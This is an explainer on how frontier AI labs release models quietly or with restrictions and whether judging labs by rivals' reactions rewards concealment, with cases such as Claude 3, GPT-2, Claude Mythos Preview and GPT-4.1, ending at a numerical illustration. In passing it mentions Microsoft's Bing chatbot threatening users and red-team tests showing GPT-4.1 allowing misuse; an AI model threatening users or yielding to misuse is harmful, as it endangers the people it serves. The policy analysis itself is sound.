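# Quiet AI releases and the practice of judging labs by how their rivals react

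## Judging a release by what rivals do next

A frontier lab is a company that builds frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The best-known frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When one of them releases a new model, the others may hurry to respond. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI therefore judge a lab partly by its rivals' reactions, and count a release against it if competitors move faster as a result. A lab can improve its record on this test by building less, but also by letting outsiders see less of what it has built, for instance by launching a strong model quietly.

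### Why racing worries people

Racing here means that developers speed up, or cut safety work, because they fear a rival will get ahead. Anthropic warned in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that competitive races could lead corporations or nations to "deploy untrustworthy AI systems". It said the results could be catastrophic, either because the systems pursue dangerous goals or because they make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. It added that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. Time for testing therefore matters, and a lab that expects a rival to catch up in six weeks has much less of it than one that expects the rival to take six months.

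Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made the same point more urgently in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. He wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" worsens every other risk, including losing control of AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. By then he wanted developers to slow their capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. His critics agree that such a race is dangerous. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) called an outright race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it.

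The complaint applies in principle to every developer, but most strongly to labs whose founders said they were in the business for the sake of safety. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started, is the main case. Its founders argued that a safety lab has to build frontier models because serious safety research needs them. They said that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods fail on weak models, and that if large models do turn out to be dangerous, somebody will need one to demonstrate it. Anthropic acknowledged that it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies, while not falling so far behind that the research lost its value. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that a lab could drop back to less advanced models, which he doubted would teach it much, or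 stay at the frontier and accept the trade-offs.

In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive. The company had not discussed how its actions would affect other labs, and he expected its founders, funders and staff all to face enormous incentives to accelerate.

### Two criteria that can disagree

People use one of two criteria to judge whether a release contributed to the AI race, and often switch between them without noticing. Under the capability-based criterion, a lab passes if its model is no more capable than the best one already on the market. Under the effect-based criterion, the judgment depends on how much the release speeds up competitors.

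Suppose a lab builds a model well ahead of any on sale and offers it to a dozen corporate customers under confidentiality agreements, without announcing it. Rivals don't hear about it and keep to their schedules, so the lab passes the effect-based criterion even though it fails the capability-based one.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the underlying model was a modest step beyond models the company already sold, so there was less to object to in its capabilities than in the attention it drew. Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the excitement had been "a starting gun" for Chinese developers, who were by then trying very aggressively to catch up.

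The capability-based criterion is easier to apply, since anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). But the effect-based criterion is closer to the harm people fear, because even a strong model contributes to a race only if it changes a rival's behaviour.

### Which effect to count

Applying the effect-based criterion requires one more decision, and people who argue about the criterion rarely say what they decided. Suppose a lab releases a model in May, and its main rival, which had planned to launch in November, launches in August instead.

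Three careful judges could report different effects for this release and all be right. The first measures the reaction that happened, and reports that the release brought the rival's launch forward by three months, to August. The second measures the reaction the lab could have foreseen in May. If a sensible forecast at the time gave even odds of no reaction and of a three-month one, the expected effect was about six weeks. The third allows for other competitors. If a second competitor's July launch would have pushed the rival into a September release anyway, the lab's release brought the rival's launch forward by only one month.

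Everyone has to live with a rival's actual reaction, but nobody knows what it will be on the day of the decision. Outsiders may never know, because the rival's original schedule is private. A lab deciding whether to launch can consider only the foreseeable reaction. That is also a fairer basis for blame, since it leaves luck out. However, the lab usually makes the forecast itself, and it has a financial interest in launching.

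The lab's causal share is the right figure for judging whether the world would be better off without this particular release, but it works poorly when many labs are competing. If any one of four releases would have set off the same rush, each of the four labs can truthfully claim that its own release made no difference, even though the rush still happened.

### Who does the judging

The test has no legal force. It works, so far as it works, because the people who apply it have something a lab wants.

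Staff can resign or refuse to work on making models more capable. Recruits can turn down an offer and tell the company why. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described asking new hires who had joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. He wrote that, almost without fail, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates did so. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) liked the mechanism but objected that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a motive to cite the practice whether or not it was why they joined, which gives the other company a false impression of how much the practice matters.

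Funders can withhold money, which matters most when a lab is young. Commentators can withhold approval, and outside researchers can withhold help. After Claude 3 came out, someone on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, asked another participant about research ideas the participant reportedly shared with Anthropic. The participant replied that they would "probably pause such things for a while".

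Labs also apply the test to themselves, and they can withhold a release. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public for a time. OpenAI uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that a launch speeds up the field.

### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, with Opus at the top of the range. The company wrote that Opus outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks, and spoke of pushing "the boundaries of AI capabilities". The programmer Simon Willison called this a really big deal in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, because no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4's scores in the year since OpenAI released it.

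It was less clear whether Opus had moved the frontier of capability. Anthropic had mostly compared it with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and conceded in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. LessWrong readers compared the published scores and found GPT-4 Turbo ahead on every benchmark that both models had taken. Nobody had yet run GPT-4 Turbo on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where Opus's lead over the older GPT-4 looked large. On 267 word puzzles from *The New York Times*, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. But several people who worked with Opus for a few hours or a day thought it was slightly better than any GPT-4.

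The likely effect on rivals seemed easier to predict. Gizmodo (2024) declared a new gold standard in its headline and added "your move, OpenAI". Two days after the launch, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) argued in *On Claude 3.0* that a company that does not want to cause a race should not be triggering such headlines. He thought OpenAI was now under a lot more pressure to release GPT-5, or at least some stopgap, quickly. Although he considered Opus a modest improvement at most, he concluded that the release had accelerated matters. One LessWrong commenter argued that even a slightly better model, or one that people merely perceive as better, can take customers from OpenAI, and could easily imagine an internal email there telling staff to move a bit faster.

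Those judgements were about the foreseeable reaction, and the actual reaction is much harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-4o about ten weeks later, and GPT-5 only in August 2025. Without knowing OpenAI's earlier plans, outsiders can't tell whether it changed either date.

Many people believed Anthropic had said its releases would not meaningfully advance the frontier, so an argument about benchmarks became one about honesty. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and an early investor in Anthropic, had talked to Amodei and come away with the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen recalled a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that left much the same impression. As he understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but it would release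 only "second-best models" and wait for someone else to raise the bar. Branwen added that the first two generations of Claude had seemed to fit that policy. One of the company's critics later reported, without giving a source, that Nishad Singh had understood the same thing. Singh was a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, another early investor in Anthropic.

Evan Hubinger, who went on to lead a safety team at Anthropic, remembered it differently. Before joining, Hubinger had tried to work out the company's strategy and never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. Hubinger described the strategy as "more amorphous than that" and said it involved thinking carefully about when to release. Critics also pointed to a leaked investor pitch that seems inconsistent with a plan to stay second. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models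 of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

Anthropic's own answer is known only secondhand, from a LessWrong commenter who reported asking the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said no, and said it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. That contradicts those who had defended the release by arguing that Opus was not really ahead. The commenter also pointed to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules from September 2023 that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Under those rules, Anthropic bases release decisions on the harm a model could do, regardless of what other companies have released, which differs from both criteria above.

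Nobody has produced a written commitment. The people who remember one are recalling private conversations, and Branwen wrote after seeing Moskovitz's account, so the two recollections are not fully independent. An earlier report deserves more weight because it predates the dispute over Claude 3. In the LessWrong discussion of *Core views*, a commenter mentioned hearing from an Anthropic employee that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack, but not at the front, to avoid accelerating the race. Most likely, Anthropic did mean for a while to stay a step behind, told people so, and then dropped the idea without announcing it. Some employees have since described something close to this, a de facto priority of the time that was never an explicit commitment, though that distinction may not reassure an investor or recruit who relied on it.

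The rule Branwen remembered also mixes the two criteria. Staying second-best limits capability, but the reason for it was that Anthropic "would not contribute to races", which is a claim about effects. A lab could stay within the limit and still cause a rush, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, or exceed it without anyone noticing.

### Taking "race dynamics" apart

Throughout March 2024, people kept saying that Claude 3 was "bad for race dynamics." Logan Riggs (2024) thought the phrase conflated several different harms and tried to separate them in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*

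One possible harm is that a rival tests its models less before release. Suppose OpenAI responds to Claude 3 by launching its next model three months early. It would have to cut time from the initial training run, the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, safety testing, or product development and user trials. OpenAI needs a model that beats Claude 3, so it would probably cut safety testing or product work rather than training. Riggs did not expect GPT-5 to be catastrophic even with less testing, and worried more about the precedent for GPT-6 and its successors. A badly tested model might even help if it misbehaved as publicly as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did when it threatened users, and the backlash forced more testing the next time.

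The other harm is that a rival moves resources from alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) to making models more capable. Riggs thought it unlikely that OpenAI would convert its existing alignment teams, because the skills and motives differ, and expected that outsiders would hear about it if it did. Future resources were the bigger concern, because OpenAI might have given more of its new hires and computing power to safety if it had a more comfortable lead. OpenAI dissolved its main long-term safety team, the Superalignment team, that May. Outsiders heard about it but had no way of tying it to Claude 3.

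Riggs treated leaked know-how as a separate harm from racing. A release can reveal information about how a model was made that helps rivals build their own, even if they don't cut any safety tests. Sometimes knowing that a model can do something is enough of a hint. When OpenAI released a version of GPT that could insert text into the middle of a passage, an outside researcher guessed that it could be trained by taking ordinary documents, moving the middle section to the end, and marking the gap. Riggs estimated that Claude 3 would, at worst, shorten the time until much more powerful AI by about three months, and doubted that the model contained anything OpenAI did not already know.

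Riggs also credited Anthropic's presence near the frontier with pushing OpenAI to spend more on safety and write its own scaling policy. Overall, Riggs thought the release probably would not lead OpenAI to release its next model sooner, though OpenAI might put less into alignment than it would have with a bigger lead. Riggs admitted that the favourable part of this assessment depends on trusting Anthropic's safety work. If that work is inadequate, other labs that copy it gain mostly a false sense of security.

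Given the breakdown, a judge should look for evidence other than launch dates, which are widely watched but a poor guide to whether a rival has cut its safety work. A rival can launch early by dropping user trials, without harming safety, or launch on schedule after quietly halving its safety tests.

Amodei calls the benefit that Riggs described, of one lab prompting others to improve, the "Race to the Top". In his November 2026 essay, he defined it as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to spread them, and he denied that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He thinks it works better for the company in the lead, which has more influence, but that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz argued that if a lab can set an example from second place, and if the standard it sets is still woefully inadequate,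 as he believes Anthropic's is, then being in the lead achieves little and speeds everyone else towards superintelligence. Amodei acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but the two disagree about whether the benefit is worth it.

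## The different ways a release can be quiet

A lab that wants to stay ahead without speeding up its rivals may try to release its best model quietly. But people use "quiet" for several kinds of conduct, some of which attract a lot of attention. For example, when OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, the decision got more news coverage than the model itself.

### Capability, access, salience and evidence

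A release is quiet if its salience is low for its capability. Salience is how much attention the release draws from rivals, customers, investors, officials and the public. Capability is what the model can do compared with others. A lack of headlines isn't enough to make a weak model's release quiet.

Releases differ in access, meaning who may use the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. They range from fully closed, where only the developer can use the model, to fully open, where anyone can download it along with the training data and code. In between, a lab can widen access in stages, run the model on its own website, sell it through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model), or let people download the model without the data and code. Most of the developer's own staff may not even know that a fully closed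 model exists. But a lab can also publicize a model it keeps fully closed, as Google did with its image generator Imagen.

Capability evidence is information about what a model can do or how fast models are improving, such as benchmark scores and the results of tests for dangerous skills. Labs publish much of it in system cards, which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Capability know-how is detailed information about how a lab made a model. Riggs treated leaks of know-how to rivals as a separate harm. Solaiman similarly distinguished material that helps outsiders analyse a model's risks, such as test results, from material that helps them replicate the model, such as training code. Training data can serve both purposes, so the two categories overlap.

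A lab decides who gets access and what evidence to publish. It has much less control over salience, which depends on what journalists, customers and rivals find interesting.

### Five practices

In a downplayed launch, a lab lets the public or any paying customer use a model but does little to promote it. It might skip the launch event, choose a modest version number, or call the model a preview. Rivals can buy access and test the model the same day, so the lab is relying on them not to care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT this way and soon lost control of how much attention it drew.

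A lab can go further and announce nothing. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses its title phrase for changes to a deployed system that materially affect what users see but that the provider doesn't disclose. It examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. None published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it was serving was the one its safety documents described. A lab could therefore put a stronger model behind an existing name, and customers might notice only that the answers had improved. The study relied on public documents and ordinary API access, which weren't enough to rule this out or to show how often labs do it.

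Under restricted access, a lab offers the model only to chosen customers or partners. A mild version is selling only to enterprises, and a strict one is limiting access to a dozen customers bound by confidentiality agreements. In a staged rollout, the lab starts with few users or a weak version of the model and expands the release over time, usually pausing at each step to look for problems. A lab can begin either practice with a press conference or with no announcement.

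A lab can also publish little or no evidence about a model, regardless of who can use it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards (short documents that serve much the same purpose as system cards), found that over 90% covered the technical categories, while often fewer than half covered the safety-critical ones. A lab's terms of service can discourage outsiders from supplying the missing evidence. Of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six had terms that restricted benchmarking, or restricted competitive use in ways that may put off independent testers.

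Internal deployment alone means that a lab's staff use a model for work such as writing code or running experiments, but the lab doesn't release it. Of the five practices, this one gives outsiders the least information.

| Practice | What rivals learn | What customers learn | What officials learn | What the wider public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downplayed launch | Almost anything about its capability that they care to test | How well it does their own work | As much as any customer, if they look | Little, unless users spread the word |
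| Restricted access | That it exists, if the lab announces it or a customer talks | A great deal if the lab chose them, otherwise no more than the public | What the lab or its partners tell them | What the lab announces or someone leaks |
| Staged rollout | What early versions or early users reveal, and a hint of what is coming | The same as early users, after a delay | The effects of each stage before the next one | The early results, often before they can use the full model |
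| Little or no evidence | The results of their own tests, if they can get access | Their own experience, with few safety results to check it against | Private test results, if a government institute had access | Outsiders' benchmarks and users' stories |
| Internal deployment alone | Rumours, leaks and what new recruits let slip | Nothing, until a product improves | What the lab reports to them | Nothing, unless the lab describes it later |

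Labs often combine these practices, and officials can know more about a release than the table's public column suggests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in March 2025 and published no safety documentation for three weeks. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) described the eventual model card as six pages long and reported that one governance expert found it "meager". Yet Google said that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). The institute may therefore have learned things about Gemini that the lawmakers who oversee the institute could not read.

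Publishing little evidence doesn't make a launch quiet. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its flagship model Grok 4 without a system card. The company claimed to have run its own evaluations but gave no details (Nolan, 2025). People who followed AI knew about the release but had little information about the model's safety.

### GPT-2, a staged rollout that made headlines

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The model could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. At first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). It released the two middle sizes in May and August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

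OpenAI limited access to GPT-2 at first, but published plenty of evidence of what it could do. The announcement included samples of the full model's writing and a table of record scores. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, GPT-2 scored 70.7%, up from a previous best of 63.7%. OpenAI also published a technical paper, but withheld the training code and the dataset. It expected that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, and hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first.

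In a look back at 2019, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 drew even more attention than the model's writing did. Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of deliberately creating hype. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* complained that few news outlets had covered the research itself.

Some of that attention came from people OpenAI was worried about. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the rollout, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described monitoring forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people there discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and attributed the discussion to the press coverage. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. OpenAI acknowledged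 that it couldn't monitor governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way.

Other labs knew what was possible and could respond to GPT-2 without access to the full model. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported conversations with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and noted that the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None of the groups had yet publicly released a model of the full 1.5-billion-parameter size, and some had copied OpenAI's staged approach, so the rollout slowed public access for a while. It gave four research organisations time to study the larger models, and OpenAI testified in Congress about synthetic media in June, before most people could use those models.

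### Claude Mythos Preview, restricted but loud

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview much more tightly and announced it even more openly, on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

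Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not make the model generally available. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* attributed that decision to "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it wasn't selling to the public.

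Anthropic published an estimate that its models were improving about 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which point in the series is taken as the start of the change. It attributed the speedup to human research rather than help from AI. It kept the details private because they were sensitive, but told outside reviewers more. The estimate therefore gave competitors capability evidence about how far ahead Anthropic was, but not the know-how that had got it there.

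Google, which develops the rival Gemini models, also got access to Mythos itself as a launch partner, and its cloud service was one of the places where participants could use the model. Anthropic had provided Mythos for defensive security work, so Google's model developers weren't necessarily free to study it. But a restricted release is one with few users, and those users may include the companies whose reactions matter most.

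The restriction therefore matters little by itself to a judge using the effect-based criterion, because a rival could get most of what it needed to decide whether to hurry from the system card. If Anthropic had given the same model to the same fifty or so organisations under confidentiality agreements and published nothing, access would have been identical but the release would have been far less salient, at least until someone disclosed it.

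*Claude Mythos Preview*, a page of notes on the system card, gives February 24 as the date when Anthropic deployed an early version of the model internally. For the six weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's staff could use a model that customers could not buy, and the public learned this only because Anthropic later chose to disclose the date.

Anthropic then relaxed the restriction in stages. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, announced access for about 150 more organisations, after the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. A week later, Fortune reported that Anthropic had released its first Mythos-class model to the public. Anthropic had gone from internal deployment alone to a public release in less than four months, and attention had peaked when only about fifty organisations had access.

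### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI did almost the opposite with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Any developer could use it through the API from the first day, but OpenAI published no system card. Kahn and Nolan reported that the company explained the omission by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks.

OpenAI publicized what GPT-4.1 could do. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, called it "a leading model for coding" and included pages of scores. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software. That beat every other OpenAI model in the comparison, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, though both outscored it on graduate-level science questions. Whether GPT-4.1 was at the frontier therefore depended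 partly on the benchmark. Outsiders could also check the figures. The research group Epoch AI ran its own tests within a day or so and got 67% on the science questions, close to OpenAI's 66%.

GPT-4.1 launched without evidence about danger comparable to what OpenAI had published for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reported how well the model resisted attempts to defeat its safeguards, how much it might help with biological weapons, and how it did on hacking challenges (it solved 53% of those at high-school level and 2% at professional level). Two outside organisations had also tested the model. But the card described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model" too, so that label is a poor explanation for GPT-4.1's lack of a card.

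In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, an OpenAI spokesperson gave another justification, pointing to a new version of the company's safety framework that focuses on severe harms and on models that might plausibly create risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't cover. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, and the LessWrong post *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade* agreed that this model probably added very little risk. But the post also reported finding not even one sentence from OpenAI saying that the usual safety tests had gone well, and objected strongly to the precedent.

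Others tried to fill the gap. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and concluded that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Part of the difference may come from the instructions, which SplxAI had written for GPT-4o. The company got better results after spending four or five hours on new instructions that followed OpenAI's advice. A month after the launch, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published some safety scores on a new website. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model did well on most of them but scored below o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on one test of resistance to misuse.

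GPT-4.1's release was hardly quiet for competitors, who could read its scores, buy access and run their own tests. The missing system card mainly affected customers, officials and members of the public who wanted to know about the model's risks and couldn't easily test for them.

### Models without names

Labs sometimes let the public try a model before saying that it is theirs. On some public leaderboards, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. A lab can enter an unreleased model under a codename, and many people then use it, most without knowing who made it.

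For two weeks before GPT-4.1 launched, developers could use it as a "stealth model" called Quasar on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Willison noted that an OpenAI employee let slip the codename during the launch livestream, and OpenRouter confirmed it.

Anonymous testing lets people see what a model can do without knowing which lab made it. Anyone could measure how well Quasar wrote code, and a rival could conclude that some company had a good new model on the way. But the rival could not be sure which company, so it could not tell whether a known competitor had improved or a new one had arrived. Meanwhile, the lab gets feedback from real users without having to defend the model under its own name. The secrecy can also attract attention, since people enjoy guessing, and it usually ends with an ordinary launch.

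### Why the conduct doesn't reveal the motive

A lab might hold a model back because it is dangerous, because competitors could copy it, or because a high-profile launch would make competitors hurry. The effect-based criterion is meant to reward the third kind of restraint. All three reasons can lead a lab to give access to the same few customers and withhold the same documents. Solaiman lists both competition and misuse as reasons for withholding training code and technical details, and a lab can sincerely hold both at once.

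OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for releasing GPT-2 in stages, while critics suspected it wanted publicity. The company's conduct fits either account. It kept to its schedule for releasing the full model even after others had released larger ones, and explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it wanted to give the field a complete test case of a staged release. That suggests OpenAI took the experiment seriously, but a company that enjoyed the publicity would also have had no reason to end it early.

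The case for a safety motive is stronger with Mythos, because the danger was specific and the first users were people who could reduce it. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary. Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) was more guarded and introduced the company's explanation with "Whatever the truth of this claim". The restriction could also have served a commercial purpose, since a model supposedly too powerful to sell attracts attention, and the participants were big companies that might become big customers. No written rule forced the decision. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quoted the system card's statement that it "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Restraint towards rivals is the least likely motive, because a lab trying not to alarm its competitors would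 be unlikely to publish how far ahead it was.

Labs can also act this way for ordinary business reasons. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API within three months, saying the newer model was as good or better at many things and much cheaper to run. *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade* raised the possibility that OpenAI also did not want rivals training their own models on GPT-4.5's answers. Either motive would have reduced developers' access to OpenAI's largest model, and developers could not tell from the withdrawal which one was behind it.

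## The argument that the test rewards concealment

Judges who can't read a lab's motives can still apply the effect-based criterion, which looks only at results. The argument that it rewards concealment has four premises:

1. Rivals respond to what they perceive, which may differ from what a lab's models can do.
2. A lab can lower what rivals perceive more cheaply than it can lower capability.
3. The lab cares about the judgement.
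4. The judges cannot see what the lab hides.

If all four premises are true, a lab that wants a better record will hide more than it holds back, because hiding earns the same credit and is easier. The lab can do this without anyone there lying.

Some people who worry about racing already rank secrecy highly. In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's early conduct, one participant ranked a lab's options from least to most acceleration of AI development: building nothing, building something in complete secrecy, building something that competitors learn about, creating hype with demonstrations, and releasing publicly with hype. The ranking is plausible as a measure of effects on rivals, but using it to judge labs would put building a secret frontier model just below building nothing. Another participant agreed with the distinctions but warned that an action can be very bad even when several others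 would have been worse.

### What rivals can work out without a launch

A rival can guess that a lab is ahead without seeing a launch, by watching whom the lab hires, how much computing power it rents and how fast its revenue grows. OpenAI pays attention to Anthropic's revenue. Axios reported in *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had accused Anthropic in a leaked memo of overstating its annualised revenue by billions of dollars. But the memo also suggests that such inferences are rough, since revenue is much easier to define than capability and the two companies still disagreed about it by billions.

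In 2022, while Anthropic was holding back its first Claude model, rumours of the project may have helped bring forward the launch of ChatGPT by more than three months. Daily Sabah carried a Reuters account, based on unnamed sources, of what happened at OpenAI. Staff were already working on a chat assistant, and officials had at one point considered launching it in March 2023 alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, the rumours prompted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to tell staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered a sudden push to ship within two weeks. ChatGPT came out on November 30.

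This shows that a lab may be unable to hide a model completely from its rivals. It doesn't refute the first premise, because a rumour is also something a rival perceives, and OpenAI was reacting to what it had heard about Claude. It also makes judging harder, because judges usually apply the criterion to releases and may never hold a lab responsible for a reaction to something it did not release. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant gave Anthropic "a fair bit of credit" for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. Another guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone saw or heard about an impressive Claude demo.

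Publicity could also slow rivals down. The LessWrong post *Anthropic AI made the right call* defended the release of Claude 3 by considering how investors would see it. OpenAI would be very attractive to fund if it alone had the clearly best version of a world-changing technology, because it could charge high prices. When several companies have comparable products, investors can't tell who will win, so they split their money and expect more competition later. A judge who accepts this reasoning would credit Anthropic for showing everyone how good Claude 3 was. The effect-based criterion therefore favours quiet only if publicity speeds rivals up on balance. It probably does, since a company that fears losing its customers may hurry even when it expects smaller profits.

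### What it costs to go unnoticed

A lab that hides a strong model can still use it internally and sell it privately to a few customers, benefits it would lose by training a weaker model instead. Hiding is also easier to reverse, because the lab can publish the model's benchmark scores tomorrow, while a model it decided not to train would take months to build. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters whether a quieter announcement would reduce acceleration, so it treated publicity as something it could adjust separately from capability.

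On the other hand, attention is worth a great deal to an AI company. Perrigo wrote in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that releasing Claude in 2022 could have earned fame and fortune for Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people. Amodei has since called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). By April 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to define the market for business customers and to convince investors that they deserved enormous valuations when they went public. A company in that position would lose a lot by letting its best model pass unnoticed, and mild disapproval from people who worry about racing is unlikely to make it do so.

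This is the most serious objection to the argument, and it limits the conclusion to labs that disapproval would hurt more than attention would help. Such labs might exist, since a company with plenty of money and a few large customers needs much less publicity than a young one selling to consumers. A lab can also keep some of the commercial benefit by showing its best results to investors and big customers under confidentiality agreements while telling the public nothing. Anthropic's pitch to investors, for example, became public only because it leaked.

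A lab may also try to avoid attention and fail. According to The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), the ChatGPT launch was so low-key that many OpenAI employees didn't realise it had happened. Some of those who knew reportedly started a betting pool on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Holding a model back can attract attention too, as it did with GPT-2 and Mythos. According to Axios, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos.

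### Labs that judge themselves

Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI* that people inside Anthropic describe its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. A company that sells itself this way could lose customers and recruits if they decide it is driving the race. A lab that never promised restraint has less to lose, so the incentive to hide is strongest at the labs that say they are most concerned about racing.

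Some labs may be concerned about racing itself rather than about praise. Before anyone outside knows it is considering a release, a conscientious lab can ask whether releasing the model would make competitors hurry. The lab is then judging its own decision and knows exactly what it has built, so it has no reason to deceive the judge.

Even a lab that applies the test in good faith has an incentive to conceal its models. If it asks only whether rivals will react, it can approve an extremely capable model as long as nobody hears about it. To avoid that, it would also have to ask whether building the model is a good idea. Sincere labs should still differ from image-conscious ones in whom they tell. A lab that only wants to avoid alarming its competitors can tell government testers about a hidden model, provided they keep it confidential, whereas a lab protecting its record would rather not tell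 anyone whose opinion matters to it.

### What the judges eventually find out

Some of the people judging a lab are its own employees. Those who might resign over racing are better placed than anyone to know about unreleased models, so the lab can't hide much from them unless it restricts information internally. Outsiders also learn things from staff who talk, leaked documents, and users who test whatever they can access.

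However, users can't test a model that only the lab's staff can use. Leaks tend to reach competitors first, because engineers at different labs know each other and change jobs. An employee who knows about a secret model may have signed an agreement not to discuss it. The evidence may also come too late. A recruit who accepts a job in March because the lab seems restrained has usually settled into it by the time a newspaper reports in September what the lab was running in February.

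Judges could respond by treating silence as a bad sign. Labs with nothing to hide would then want to say so, which would make the silent ones look worse. But a lab can't easily prove that it doesn't have a stronger model. Even if it shows visitors every model it admits to having, they won't know whether there is another.

### An illustration with numbers

The following example shows how the incentives fit together. It is only an illustration, and the numbers don't describe any real lab.

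A lab chooses the capability of its next model, c, and how visible to make it, v. Visibility runs from 0.2 to 1, because some information always gets out. The lab wants to make this total as large as possible:

10c + 4vc − λvc − 2.5c²

The first term is what capability is worth to the lab even if nobody outside notices. The second is the value of attention from customers, investors and recruits. Rivals react to the capability they can see, so their reaction is vc, and λ is the penalty judges impose for each unit of that reaction. The last term is the cost of building the model, which rises faster and faster as the model gets more capable.

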